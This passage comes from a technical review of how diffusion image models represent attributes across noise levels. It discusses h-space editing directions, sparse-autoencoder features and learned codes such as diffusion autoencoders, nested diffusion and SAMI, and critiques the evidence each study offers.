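A Gaussian feature with variance 1 shows how both results can be right. The table gives the final change in this feature, in standard deviations, when each of 1,000 steps shifts the noise estimate by 0.1. It assumes an ideal denoiser and the linear schedule.

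| Where the shift enters | Same shift at every step | Independent random shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 0.57 | about 0.02 |
| Clean estimate only | about 80 | about 2.7 |

Kwon and colleagues illustrated the cancellation with random perturbations, which do almost nothing when they enter both terms. A consistent direction, like the ones Haas and colleagues used, adds up to a visible change. With the asymmetric update, the same random shifts would ruin the image, and Kwon and colleagues did see severe distortion when they perturbed the noise estimate that way. (The total effect of asymmetric shifts also grows with the number of steps. Kwon and colleagues train with 40 steps and generate with 1,000, and they scale each offset down by the same ratio.)

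Perturbing $h_t$ preserved realism much better. A random offset as large as the one for a smile changed the face slightly, and one three times as large produced varied changes, but the face stayed realistic in both cases. The expanding half of the network seems to turn many different bottleneck activations into plausible pictures.

### Ways to find a direction

Kwon and colleagues use CLIP to find offsets. They train a small network to produce the offset from $h_t$ and $t$, while the diffusion model stays frozen. The loss is lower when the change in the clean estimate matches the difference between two texts, such as "face" and "smiling face", and it penalises other changes. Training uses 1,000 images and takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

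They apply the offset only from level $T$ down to a level $t_\text{edit}$, citing Choi and colleagues for the view that high noise levels generate high-level content. To find $t_\text{edit}$, they compare the sampler's clean estimate with the original image and stop editing once the LPIPS distance has fallen to 0.33. By then, the estimate has nearly all the visual attributes of the image. For larger changes, such as turning a face into a Pixar character, they use a lower threshold, which lengthens the editing interval. If the CLIP distance between the two texts is 0.3, the threshold is about 0.23. At low noise, they switch to a stochastic sampler to improve picture quality. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on this three-stage process.

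The editing interval is not independent evidence that high noise levels settle the subject, because the method assumes this from the start.

Haas and colleagues find editing directions without using text. In their first method, they generate many faces and, at each noise level, compute the principal components of the activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. They then join the first component from every level into one editing direction, the second into another, and so on. Some of these directions change pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length caused only minor changes, and making them longer degraded the image.

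Haas and colleagues' second method analyses a single image using the Jacobian $\partial\hat{e}/\partial h_t$. Its leading singular vectors are the changes in $h_t$ that alter the predicted image most. Park and colleagues instead used the Jacobian of $h_t$ with respect to $x_t$ to find changes to the noisy image. Haas and colleagues found local edits that the principal components mostly did not capture, such as closing the eyes or raising the eyebrows. The directions also worked on other faces, and a mask can restrict the search to one region.

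The third method uses labels from a classifier, which scores generated faces for attributes such as glasses. The direction is the average activation of high-scoring faces minus that of low-scoring ones. For a smile, a few labelled examples were enough in h-space, while the same method on $x_T$ needed more than 200. Much of that gap probably comes from the randomness of $x_T$. Averaging the difference over 200 pairs of starting noises still leaves a random error about a tenth as long as one starting noise.

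Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, instead train a network to invent directions. The training works as follows:

1. Generate an image from random starting noise.
2. Pick one of $K$ directions and a strength at random. A *shift block* turns them into offsets, and the sampler generates a second image from the same starting noise.
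3. A *reconstructor* looks at both images and guesses which direction and strength produced the change.

Training the shift block and the reconstructor together favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart, whether or not those effects are meaningful. On MNIST, the first version shifted every digit to a fixed, meaningless pattern, which made the reconstructor's task easy. Penalising pixel changes did not fix this, so Zhang and colleagues added a *discriminator*, a network trained to distinguish shifted images from ordinary generated ones, and trained the shift block to make that distinction harder. The remaining directions change images in distinct and realistic ways, but people still have to name the directions by looking at the images.

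### Whether a direction stays the same across noise levels

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space is consistent across noise levels, so the offset for a given attribute is roughly the same at each one. This is relevant to whether noise levels form a hierarchy of concepts, because if a denoiser uses one direction for "smile" throughout, its levels represent at least some concepts in the same way.

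The researchers averaged the offsets over 20 images at each noise level, then averaged the results over the whole editing interval. For attributes within the training domain, this single offset produced almost the same pictures as the original offsets. For other domains, they kept the level-specific offsets to avoid unexpected differences.

Averaging the offsets is a lenient test of whether they agree across noise levels. If the offsets in the first and second halves of the interval were unrelated, their average would still push towards a smile at every step, at half strength, because it would contain half of each. Comparing the angles between offsets at different levels would be more direct. The test also leaves out the lower noise levels, which fall outside the editing interval.

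The evidence for linearity, meaning that doubling an offset roughly doubles its effect and that two offsets can be combined, also consists mainly of illustrated examples. In one striking example, reversing the offset for a smile removed the smile, even though training had used only the positive direction. The numerical comparison measured the quality of the edits, not their linearity or consistency. In it, 80 participants chose between these edits and those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. They preferred the h-space edits in 95% of cases for ordinary face attributes, 63% for faces in unseen domains and 77% for churches.

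Haas and colleagues give some indirect support for consistency. They found that a Jacobian direction from one noise level had meaningful effects when applied at every level. Also, joining the principal components works only if components of the same rank have compatible effects at different noise levels.

On the other hand, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Decoding Diffusion*, state that activations sampled directly from the network are noisy and inconsistent across timesteps, though they do not measure how much. They accept that carefully trained offsets can be consistent. The two statements are compatible if an activation has the form

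$$h_t = m_t + c\,v + \text{variation from the starting noise},$$

where $m_t$ depends on the noise level, $v$ is the direction for a smile, and $c$ is 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise. Activations from different levels can then be far apart because $m_t$ changes, while $v$ stays the same. Neither paper establishes that real activations follow this formula.

Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by using a latent consistency model, which learns to jump from a noisy latent almost directly to a clean one. They record activations only at the first step and compare prompts that share the same starting noise. In one experiment, they made neutral prompts by removing the gendered words from descriptions of men and women in ten professions. For teachers, the female and male prompts' activations were about equally far from the neutral prompt's, and 58% of the images from neutral prompts showed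 women. For pilots, the female prompts' activations were clearly further away, and under 2% of the images showed women. Across the ten professions, the correlation between the female prompts' relative distance and the share of images showing women is about −0.86. The starting noise contains no information about gender or profession, so these differences in activations must come from the prompt.

*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that clusters of activations for different artists stay well separated at all the timesteps tested, and concludes that h-space is stable. Separate clusters show that an artist's style is recognisable at each of those steps, but the direction that separates two artists could still rotate between steps.

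### Features that appear at each stage

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) train a separate *sparse autoencoder* at each of three noise levels in Stable Diffusion v1.4, so they don't have to assume that directions are constant across noise levels. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from a few features chosen from a long learned list, which tends to make each feature easier to interpret. Each position at the bottleneck has 1,280 values, and the autoencoder reconstructs them from 10 or 20 of 5,120 features. With 20 features, it explains only 57% to 63% of the variance.

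To name the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used other vision models to outline the objects in them. A feature gets the label "dog" if the area where it is active overlaps enough with the outlines of dogs. They then used the active features to predict where each object in a prompt would appear.

At the first of 50 steps, when the clean estimate had no recognisable content, the bottleneck features predicted the objects' areas with an average IoU of about 0.26. IoU is the overlap of two regions divided by the total area they cover, so for two regions of equal size, 0.26 means that about 41% of each lies inside the other. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of the process, when the layout was mostly final.

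Because the sampler was deterministic, being able to predict the layout early does not show that the first step settles it. Some objects also have usual places, such as sky at the top, so even a method that ignored the activations would score above zero. Comparing against a baseline that always predicts each object's average position would show how much the activations add.

Tinaz and colleagues also changed the features during generation. In one test, they tried to confine an object, such as a dog or an apple, to a chosen quarter of the image. In another, on 1,000 images, they strengthened features for a cartoon look, sea and sand, or paintings. They counted an edit as successful if it increased the image's CLIP similarity to the concept, and used LPIPS to measure how much these edits changed the picture. The SNRs below assume Stable Diffusion's standard schedule.

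| Stage | SNR | Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Style similarity increased | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.005–0.19 | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 0.19–3.1 | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | above 3.1 | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Edits early in denoising could move objects, but attempts to change the style at that stage rearranged the picture without producing the intended style. Edits in the middle changed the style and left the objects in place. Late edits affected only minor texture.

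The early location edits were ten times as strong as the middle ones. Tinaz and colleagues attribute this difference to information leaking around the edit through the skip connections and through the second, unprompted run of the denoiser. A middle edit at the same strength might have had a larger effect, although the weaker one already distorted some images. The style features also differed between stages. Tinaz and colleagues chose them at the middle stage, then used the features with the most similar word labels at the other two, so the early failures may come partly from poorly matched features.

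They describe artistic style as more abstract than layout and conclude that such high-level concepts emerge later. This is the opposite of a hierarchy that runs from abstract concepts at high noise to concrete ones at low noise. An order from large features to small ones explains the result more easily, since the successful style edits changed features such as the smoothness of lines and the texture of sand, which are smaller than the arrangement of objects.

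The result also seems to conflict with the prompt experiments of Sammani and colleagues, in which style had to be added to the prompt especially early. But editing activations directly does not depend on whether the network still responds to new words, so the last step at which an attribute can be changed can differ between the two methods. The styles also differed, and giving an image a cartoon-like surface may take fewer changes than drawing the whole picture as a sketch.

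Some features did become more specific as the noise fell. At the middle level, features labelled "church" covered the whole building, while at the end they left out the doors and windows. The average similarity between the object names attached to each feature also rose, from 0.59 at the first step to 0.66 at the last. This fits a move from broad concepts to narrow ones, but early features also predict object areas less accurately. A feature with a blurred outline will overlap several neighbouring objects and get mixed labels, even if the concept it represents is no broader.

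### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit shows that changing the activations can produce a recognisable change in the image. It does not show that the model has a separate variable for that attribute. Haas and colleagues measured this problem by editing five attributes and using CLIP to score the effect on all five. They then corrected each direction by subtracting its projections onto the other four. For two directions, the correction is

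$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2.$$

The table compares the change in the intended attribute with the largest change in any other.

| Edit | Intended change, before | Largest other change, before | Intended change, after | Largest other change, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
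| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Before the correction, adding glasses changed the age score twice as much as the glasses score. Subtracting the projections made the intended effect the largest in every row, but it also increased the glasses edit's effect on the hat score from 0.14 to 0.36. The correction makes directions perpendicular in activation space, which does not guarantee that their effects on the picture are independent.

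CLIP may also confuse the attributes when it scores them. The problem is greater when CLIP is used both to create the direction and to score it, because a good score then partly shows that training succeeded. In the style test of Tinaz and colleagues, 69% of early edits counted as successful even though the pictures shown did not take on the intended style. An edit that changes the image at random would increase the similarity about half the time, so the size of the increase is more informative. The increase averaged 0.021 for middle edits and less than 0.01 for early and late ones.

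Results on aligned faces make these directions look more general than they are, as they do for edits to the noisy image. When Haas and colleagues applied their unsupervised methods to models of churches and bedrooms, the directions still changed the pictures but were harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues, however, edited images of dogs, churches and bedrooms, using CLIP to define what each direction should change. They also note that their method seldom changes the overall style or the objects around the main one.

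Their most surprising edits are the best reason not to assume that a successful edit reveals a variable the model already had. They produced factories and department stores with a model trained on churches, and Neanderthals with one trained on celebrity portraits. The models are very unlikely to have had ready-made variables for these subjects. CLIP and the small offset network supplied the target, and the diffusion model supplied shapes and textures that could be combined to approach it. Smiles are common in the training photographs and may well have their own direction in the network, but a successful smile edit is not enough to show that they do.

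The swap experiment of Haas and colleagues is better evidence because it uses activations that the network itself produced, with no training towards a target. Measurements over many pairs of images would make the evidence stronger. So would swapping activations at only a few noise levels at a time, to show which levels carry gender or pose. Edits at two separate levels, such as those of Kong, Chen and colleagues, show where an attribute can still change, but not where the network normally determines it.

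Transformers have no U-Net bottleneck, but Tinaz and colleagues expect similar concepts to appear in them because both architectures are trained with the same denoising objective. *TIDE* (2025) and *D-Scope* (2026) already apply sparse autoencoders to diffusion transformers. Two denoisers can give the same output for every noisy image, and so define the same hierarchical model with the same ELBO, while their internal activations differ completely. A direction in $h_t$ is therefore specific to a particular network, not to the noise level. One could train a U-Net and a transformer on the same images and compare the SNR at which each attribute becomes editable. If the thresholds agreed, the order in which attributes become editable would probably come from the images and the noise, and if they differed, it would probably come from the architecture.

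## Adding a learned code to the noise hierarchy

Researchers who edit activations have to search for directions in a network that wasn't trained to have them. They could instead build a usable code into the model. A plain diffusion model has a fixed encoder, latents as large as the image, and a single noise schedule for the whole image. Several models change one or more of these properties, and their improvements are evidence of what noise levels lack on their own.

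### A noising process that learns

Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffEnc*, make a small change. The noising process still adds Gaussian noise on a schedule, but a network first alters the image in a way that depends on the noise level:

$$x_t = a_t\, m_t(x_0) + s_t e, \qquad m_t(x_0) = a_t^2 x_0 + s_t^2\, y_t(x_0).$$

Here $y_t(x_0)$ is the network's output, which is the same size as the image. At low noise $m_t$ is almost identical to the image, and at high noise it consists mostly of the network's output. The sampler never uses this encoder, so generation takes no longer than before.

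Moving up a level now adds noise and also shifts the latent by $a_t(m_t - m_{t-1})$, which depends on the clean image. Because every level uses the image again, the data-processing inequality no longer applies. In principle, a high-noise latent could contain information about the subject that the latent below it lacks.

In practice, a diffusion model evidently gains very little likelihood from a learned encoder. On CIFAR-10, large models trained with three random seeds averaged 2.620 bits per dimension with the learned encoder and 2.641 without it (p = 0.03). Small models reached 2.783 either way, and on ImageNet photographs 32 pixels wide both versions scored 3.46. But likelihood is a poor guide to what the latent variables represent. The large models' gain on CIFAR-10 is about 65 bits per image out of roughly 8,100, while identifying the class takes at most 3.3 bits, so an encoder could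 store the class at high noise with almost no effect on likelihood.

Nielsen and colleagues also plotted how $m_t$ changes between levels. At high noise the changes affect global properties, such as the approximate position of objects, while at low noise they are finer and mostly increase contrast. The encoder learned this coarse-to-fine order in training, but the plots do not show whether it treats different subjects differently.

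*DiffEnc* also asks whether the decoder could use a different variance from the encoder's step between neighbouring levels. Let $w$ be the encoder's variance divided by the decoder's, and $d$ the number of colour values. Each level's KL divergence then gains the term

$$\frac{d}{2}\,(w - 1 - \log w),$$

which is zero only when $w = 1$. For $w = 1.1$ it costs about 0.0023 nats per colour value. Over 1,000 levels that adds up to 3.4 bits, more than the entire code length of the models above, and ten times as many levels would cost ten times as much. The squared-error terms approach a finite integral as the levels multiply, but this term grows without limit, so an infinitely deep model needs equal variances. (A sufficiently fine record of a noisy path reveals the variance of its steps, which makes any mismatch easy to detect.) With finitely many levels, the best decoder variance is slightly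 larger than the encoder's, to allow for error in the predicted mean.

### Separate schedules for separate parts

*Sequential Data Generation with Groupwise Diffusion Process* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses grouped noise schedules and leaves the encoder fixed. In the strictest version, the schedule adds noise to one group at a time, so generation finishes one group before starting the next. Models with grouped schedules include some autoregressive models, which generate an image piece by piece, and some cascaded models, which generate a small image and then enlarge it.

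The schedule limits what each group's noise can affect, a control that a plain $x_T$ does not offer. With a deterministic sampler and an ideal denoiser, changing the last group's noise does not change the other groups, because they are already denoised. Changing the first group's noise can alter every group, because the later groups must be consistent with the first.

When the groups are frequency bands, finishing each band before starting the next is the opposite extreme from Falck and colleagues' EqualSNR. Ordinary flat noise lies in between, because its bands overlap in time. But bands separate features only by size, so a distant dog and a nearby dog's eye would fall in the same group.

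### One compact code

Neither change produces a code smaller than the image. In *DiffuseGAE*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2023) list the lack of a low-dimensional, interpretable code among the weaknesses of diffusion models compared with VAEs and GANs. Preechakul and colleagues introduced such a code in 2022 with the *diffusion autoencoder*, which Lu, Wu and colleagues describe and extend in *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation*.

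An encoder turns the clean image into a code $z$ of 512 numbers. The denoiser receives $z$ at every noise level, along with $x_t$. Both networks train on the usual noise-prediction loss, so the encoder learns to store whatever helps the denoiser most. To reconstruct an image, one computes $z$, recovers $x_T$ by DDIM inversion, and generates the image from both.

Replacing the recovered $x_T$ with fresh noise shows what the code leaves out. Lu and colleagues did this for 30,000 CelebA-HQ portraits with models trained on FFHQ faces. They used images 128 pixels wide and 100 sampling steps.

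| Model | Starting noise | Squared error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion, no code | recovered | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| Diffusion autoencoder | random | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Diffusion autoencoder | recovered | 0.00006 | 0.011 |
| Hierarchical version | random | 0.003 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical version | recovered | 0.00005 | 0.009 |

When the diffusion autoencoder decodes from random noise instead of the recovered noise, its squared error is about 115 times as large. The missing information is mostly background and fine detail, which only $x_T$ contains. But its LPIPS distance is 0.073, close to plain diffusion's 0.063, even though the code has about 1% as many numbers as the image.

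The plain model's $x_T$ should determine the image exactly, so its errors come from inverting the sampler in only 100 steps. Adding the code makes the inversion far more accurate, and the covariance identity from the section on noisy images suggests why. On average, images compatible with both $x_t$ and $z$ vary less than those compatible with $x_t$ alone, so the denoiser's estimate changes less as $x_t$ changes. Reusing the estimate from a neighbouring level therefore introduces less error.

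In an ideal model, $x_T$ has the same Gaussian distribution for every value of $z$, so the two are independent and $x_T$ contains only what the code leaves out. Once $z$ is given, the noise levels determine only the details it doesn't record. If $z$ records that a face is smiling, continuations from every noise level will show a smile, just as every continuation shows a lemur when the prompt specifies one.

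### Several codes

To edit an attribute in a diffusion autoencoder, one trains a linear classifier on the code $z$ and moves $z$ along the classifier's weight vector. This often changes other attributes. Making a face older tends to add glasses, and arching the eyebrows tends to make the face more feminine.

Lu and colleagues hoped to reduce both this entanglement and the loss of detail by using five codes of 512 numbers. Each code comes from a different layer of the encoder and enters the denoiser at the matching layer. They expected the coarse layers to hold structure and the fine layers to hold colour and texture. These layers do not correspond to noise levels, because the denoiser uses all five codes at every step.

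With random starting noise, the five codes cut the squared error by more than half. The extra capacity does not explain this, since widening the single code to 2,560 numbers did not reduce the error as much. The hierarchical models also reconstructed images better after 340,000 training steps than the single-code models did after 1,020,000. When people compared reconstructions from random noise, they preferred the hierarchical version in 82.5% of cases and the original in 11.7%.

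The separation of attributes is less complete. Combining the coarse codes from one photograph with the fine codes from another produces plausible mixtures, but the only evidence is example images. To edit a single attribute, Lu and colleagues also had to truncate the classifier's direction, keeping its largest weights and setting the rest to zero. When people judged how well edits isolated an attribute, they chose the hierarchical model with truncation 76.2% of the time and the same model without it 22.8% of the time. Splitting the code by layer therefore left much of the entanglement in place, perhaps because attributes such as age and glasses depend on the same layers.

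### A chain from features to pixels

*Nested Diffusion Models Using Hierarchical Latent Priors* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the hierarchy people once hoped VAEs would learn. Its method chains up to five diffusion models. The first generates a short description of the whole image, the next ones generate successively longer descriptions using the earlier outputs, and the last generates the image's compressed code.

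The descriptions come from a frozen, pretrained vision network. It produces the top code from the whole image, the next code from the image's four quarters, and so on down. With five levels, the codes have 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 numbers, compared with 196,608 colour values in the image. Because the codes are not trained together with the generator, the method avoids the instability of hierarchical VAEs.

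It still has a version of their main problem: some levels go unused. In a two-level test, Zhang and colleagues gave the image generator a 256-number code from a real photograph, and the generator almost reproduced the photograph. A code this informative leaves almost nothing for the levels between it and the image to determine. They therefore added Gaussian noise to the codes during training. If each number in the code has variance 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 limits it to half a bit of information.

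The table gives FID on ImageNet without class labels or guidance. The columns differ in the noise on the lowest code above the image level, and the higher codes keep the settings that worked best in shallower models.

| Levels | No noise | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (enlarged to match the computation of 5 levels) | 45.19 | – | – |
| 2 | 19.32 | 20.66 | 27.40 |
| 3 | 20.34 | 19.00 | 23.37 |
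| 4 | 17.67 | 15.14 | 16.27 |
| 5 | 19.04 | 11.88 | 11.05 |

Going from two levels to five hardly helps unless noise is added to that code. With the noise, FID falls to 11.05, for about 27% more computation than the original single-level model. The largest gain comes from the first code, which lowers FID from 45.19 to 19.32. Class labels help about as much, giving the enlarged single-level model an FID of 19.74. The frozen network brings in knowledge from its own training, so these scores reflect good features as well as the hierarchy. More levels do not always help. On COCO captions with guidance, FID rose from 4.72 with two levels to 5.92 with three.

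The choice of features has a large effect on FID. On COCO without guidance, the single-level baseline scored 14.98. With three levels, FID was 10.96 using features from MAE, a network trained to fill in missing patches, and 6.78 using features from DINO, which are much better at placing images of the same class near one another. Zhang and colleagues also show examples in which an image's nearest neighbours have related subjects when distance is measured between CLIP features, but not when it is measured between the codes of an image-compressing VAE.

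Noise can produce an abstraction if it acts on a representation that already groups images by meaning. In a feature space where a black dog and a white dog are close together, the same kind of noise hides which dog it is but leaves it recognizable as a dog. The objection that a noisy image is a degraded copy and not an abstraction relied on distances between pixel values instead.

### Diffusion inside a VAE

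In *Disentangled representations via score-based variational autoencoders*, Lyo, Simoncelli and Savin (2025) learn the code without a ready-made vision network. Their model, SAMI, is a VAE whose decoder is a diffusion model. Its loss is the denoising error given a code $z$, plus a KL penalty that keeps the encoder's distribution close to a standard Gaussian. For face images 64 pixels wide, the code has 256 numbers.

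No network reads the code directly. Instead, the encoder also processes the noisy image, and its gradient corrects the ordinary estimate of the clean one:

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t, z) = \hat{x}_0(x_t) + \frac{s_t^2}{a_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log q(z|x_t).$$

The correction moves the estimate towards images that the encoder would map to the code $z$. At high noise, the encoder must therefore recognise the attributes that are still visible, and its output must reflect uncertainty about the rest. When Lyo and colleagues added noise to a photograph, the encoder's variance rose at different rates for different latents. Latents whose variance changed a lot tended to control finer features, such as eye and mouth movements.

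They also argue that the model should give each feature its own latent. They assume that images come from independent features, and that coarser features stay readable at higher noise. Because the encoder's Gaussian has a diagonal covariance, its latents are independent given $x_t$. If two latents $z_i$ and $z_j$ both describe a feature $y_k$, then

$$I(z_i; y_k|x_t) + I(z_j; y_k|x_t) \le I(z_i; z_j|x_t) + H(y_k|x_t),$$

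where $H$ is the entropy, or how much remains to be learned about the feature. The first term on the right is zero, so the two latents cannot each hold a full copy. From this, Lyo and colleagues conclude that only one latent should describe each feature.

The inequality rules out duplicates, but it allows a feature to be split. If $y_k$ has four equally likely values, two latents can each supply one bit and together reach the two-bit limit. The proof also assumes the features are independent given the noisy image, which is often false. A face may look dim because of weak light or dark skin, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. Most importantly, the argument assumes that features are ordered by noise level, so it cannot show that this order reflects meaning.

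The experiments partly support the claim. On CelebA, SAMI scored 0.583 on Total AUROC Difference, which is higher when single latents detect single attributes. Diffusion autoencoders scored 0.155 and β-VAE, a VAE with a stronger KL penalty, scored 0.088, but EncDiff, another diffusion-based model, scored 0.638. SAMI captured only three of the 40 labelled attributes. Most of its latents kept their meaning only near the image under study, and many of the exceptions encoded pixel noise or lighting.

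On dSprites, a set of simple shapes with known factors, SAMI's scores were about average for VAEs: 0.882 for modularity and 0.117 for DCI disentanglement, both out of 1. Lyo and colleagues point out that most of the variation in dSprites falls within a narrow range of spatial scales. If that is why the advantage disappears, the noise levels help to separate features only when they differ in size. This remains a guess because the metrics differ between the two datasets.

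### Where the separation comes from

The table compares the models on the size of the code, whether training shapes it, and whether separate parts of it control separate attributes.

| Model | Smaller than the image? | Learned? | Separate control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | no | no | no, each latent is cumulative |
| DiffEnc | no | yes | coarse and fine changes at different levels, no test of attributes |
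| Group-wise schedules | no | no | yes, for parts or frequency bands chosen in advance |
| Diffusion autoencoder | yes, but it also needs $x_T$ for detail | yes | no, one entangled code |
| Hierarchical diffusion autoencoder | yes, with the same need | yes | partly, after truncation |
| Nested diffusion | yes | only in the vision network's earlier training | from subject to detail, in illustrated examples |
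| SAMI | yes | yes | for a few attributes, mostly locally |

Each of these models uses something besides noise levels to separate attributes. One uses a hand-made schedule, and the others use the layers of an encoder, a pre-trained feature space or a penalty on the code. The amount of noise sets how much information passes through a level, and the representation being noised determines which distinctions disappear first. In pixel space, those are mostly distinctions of size and contrast.

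A plain denoiser can still learn about attributes. Lyo and colleagues froze an existing diffusion model of faces and trained only an encoder, which produces a code of 512 numbers. The generated faces shared the lighting, expression and hairline of the photograph that supplied the code. Some of the knowledge of these attributes must be in the encoder, which had its own training set of 30,000 faces. But the frozen denoiser could already generate any of these expressions and hairlines. It lacked a variable that records them separately from the rest of the picture.
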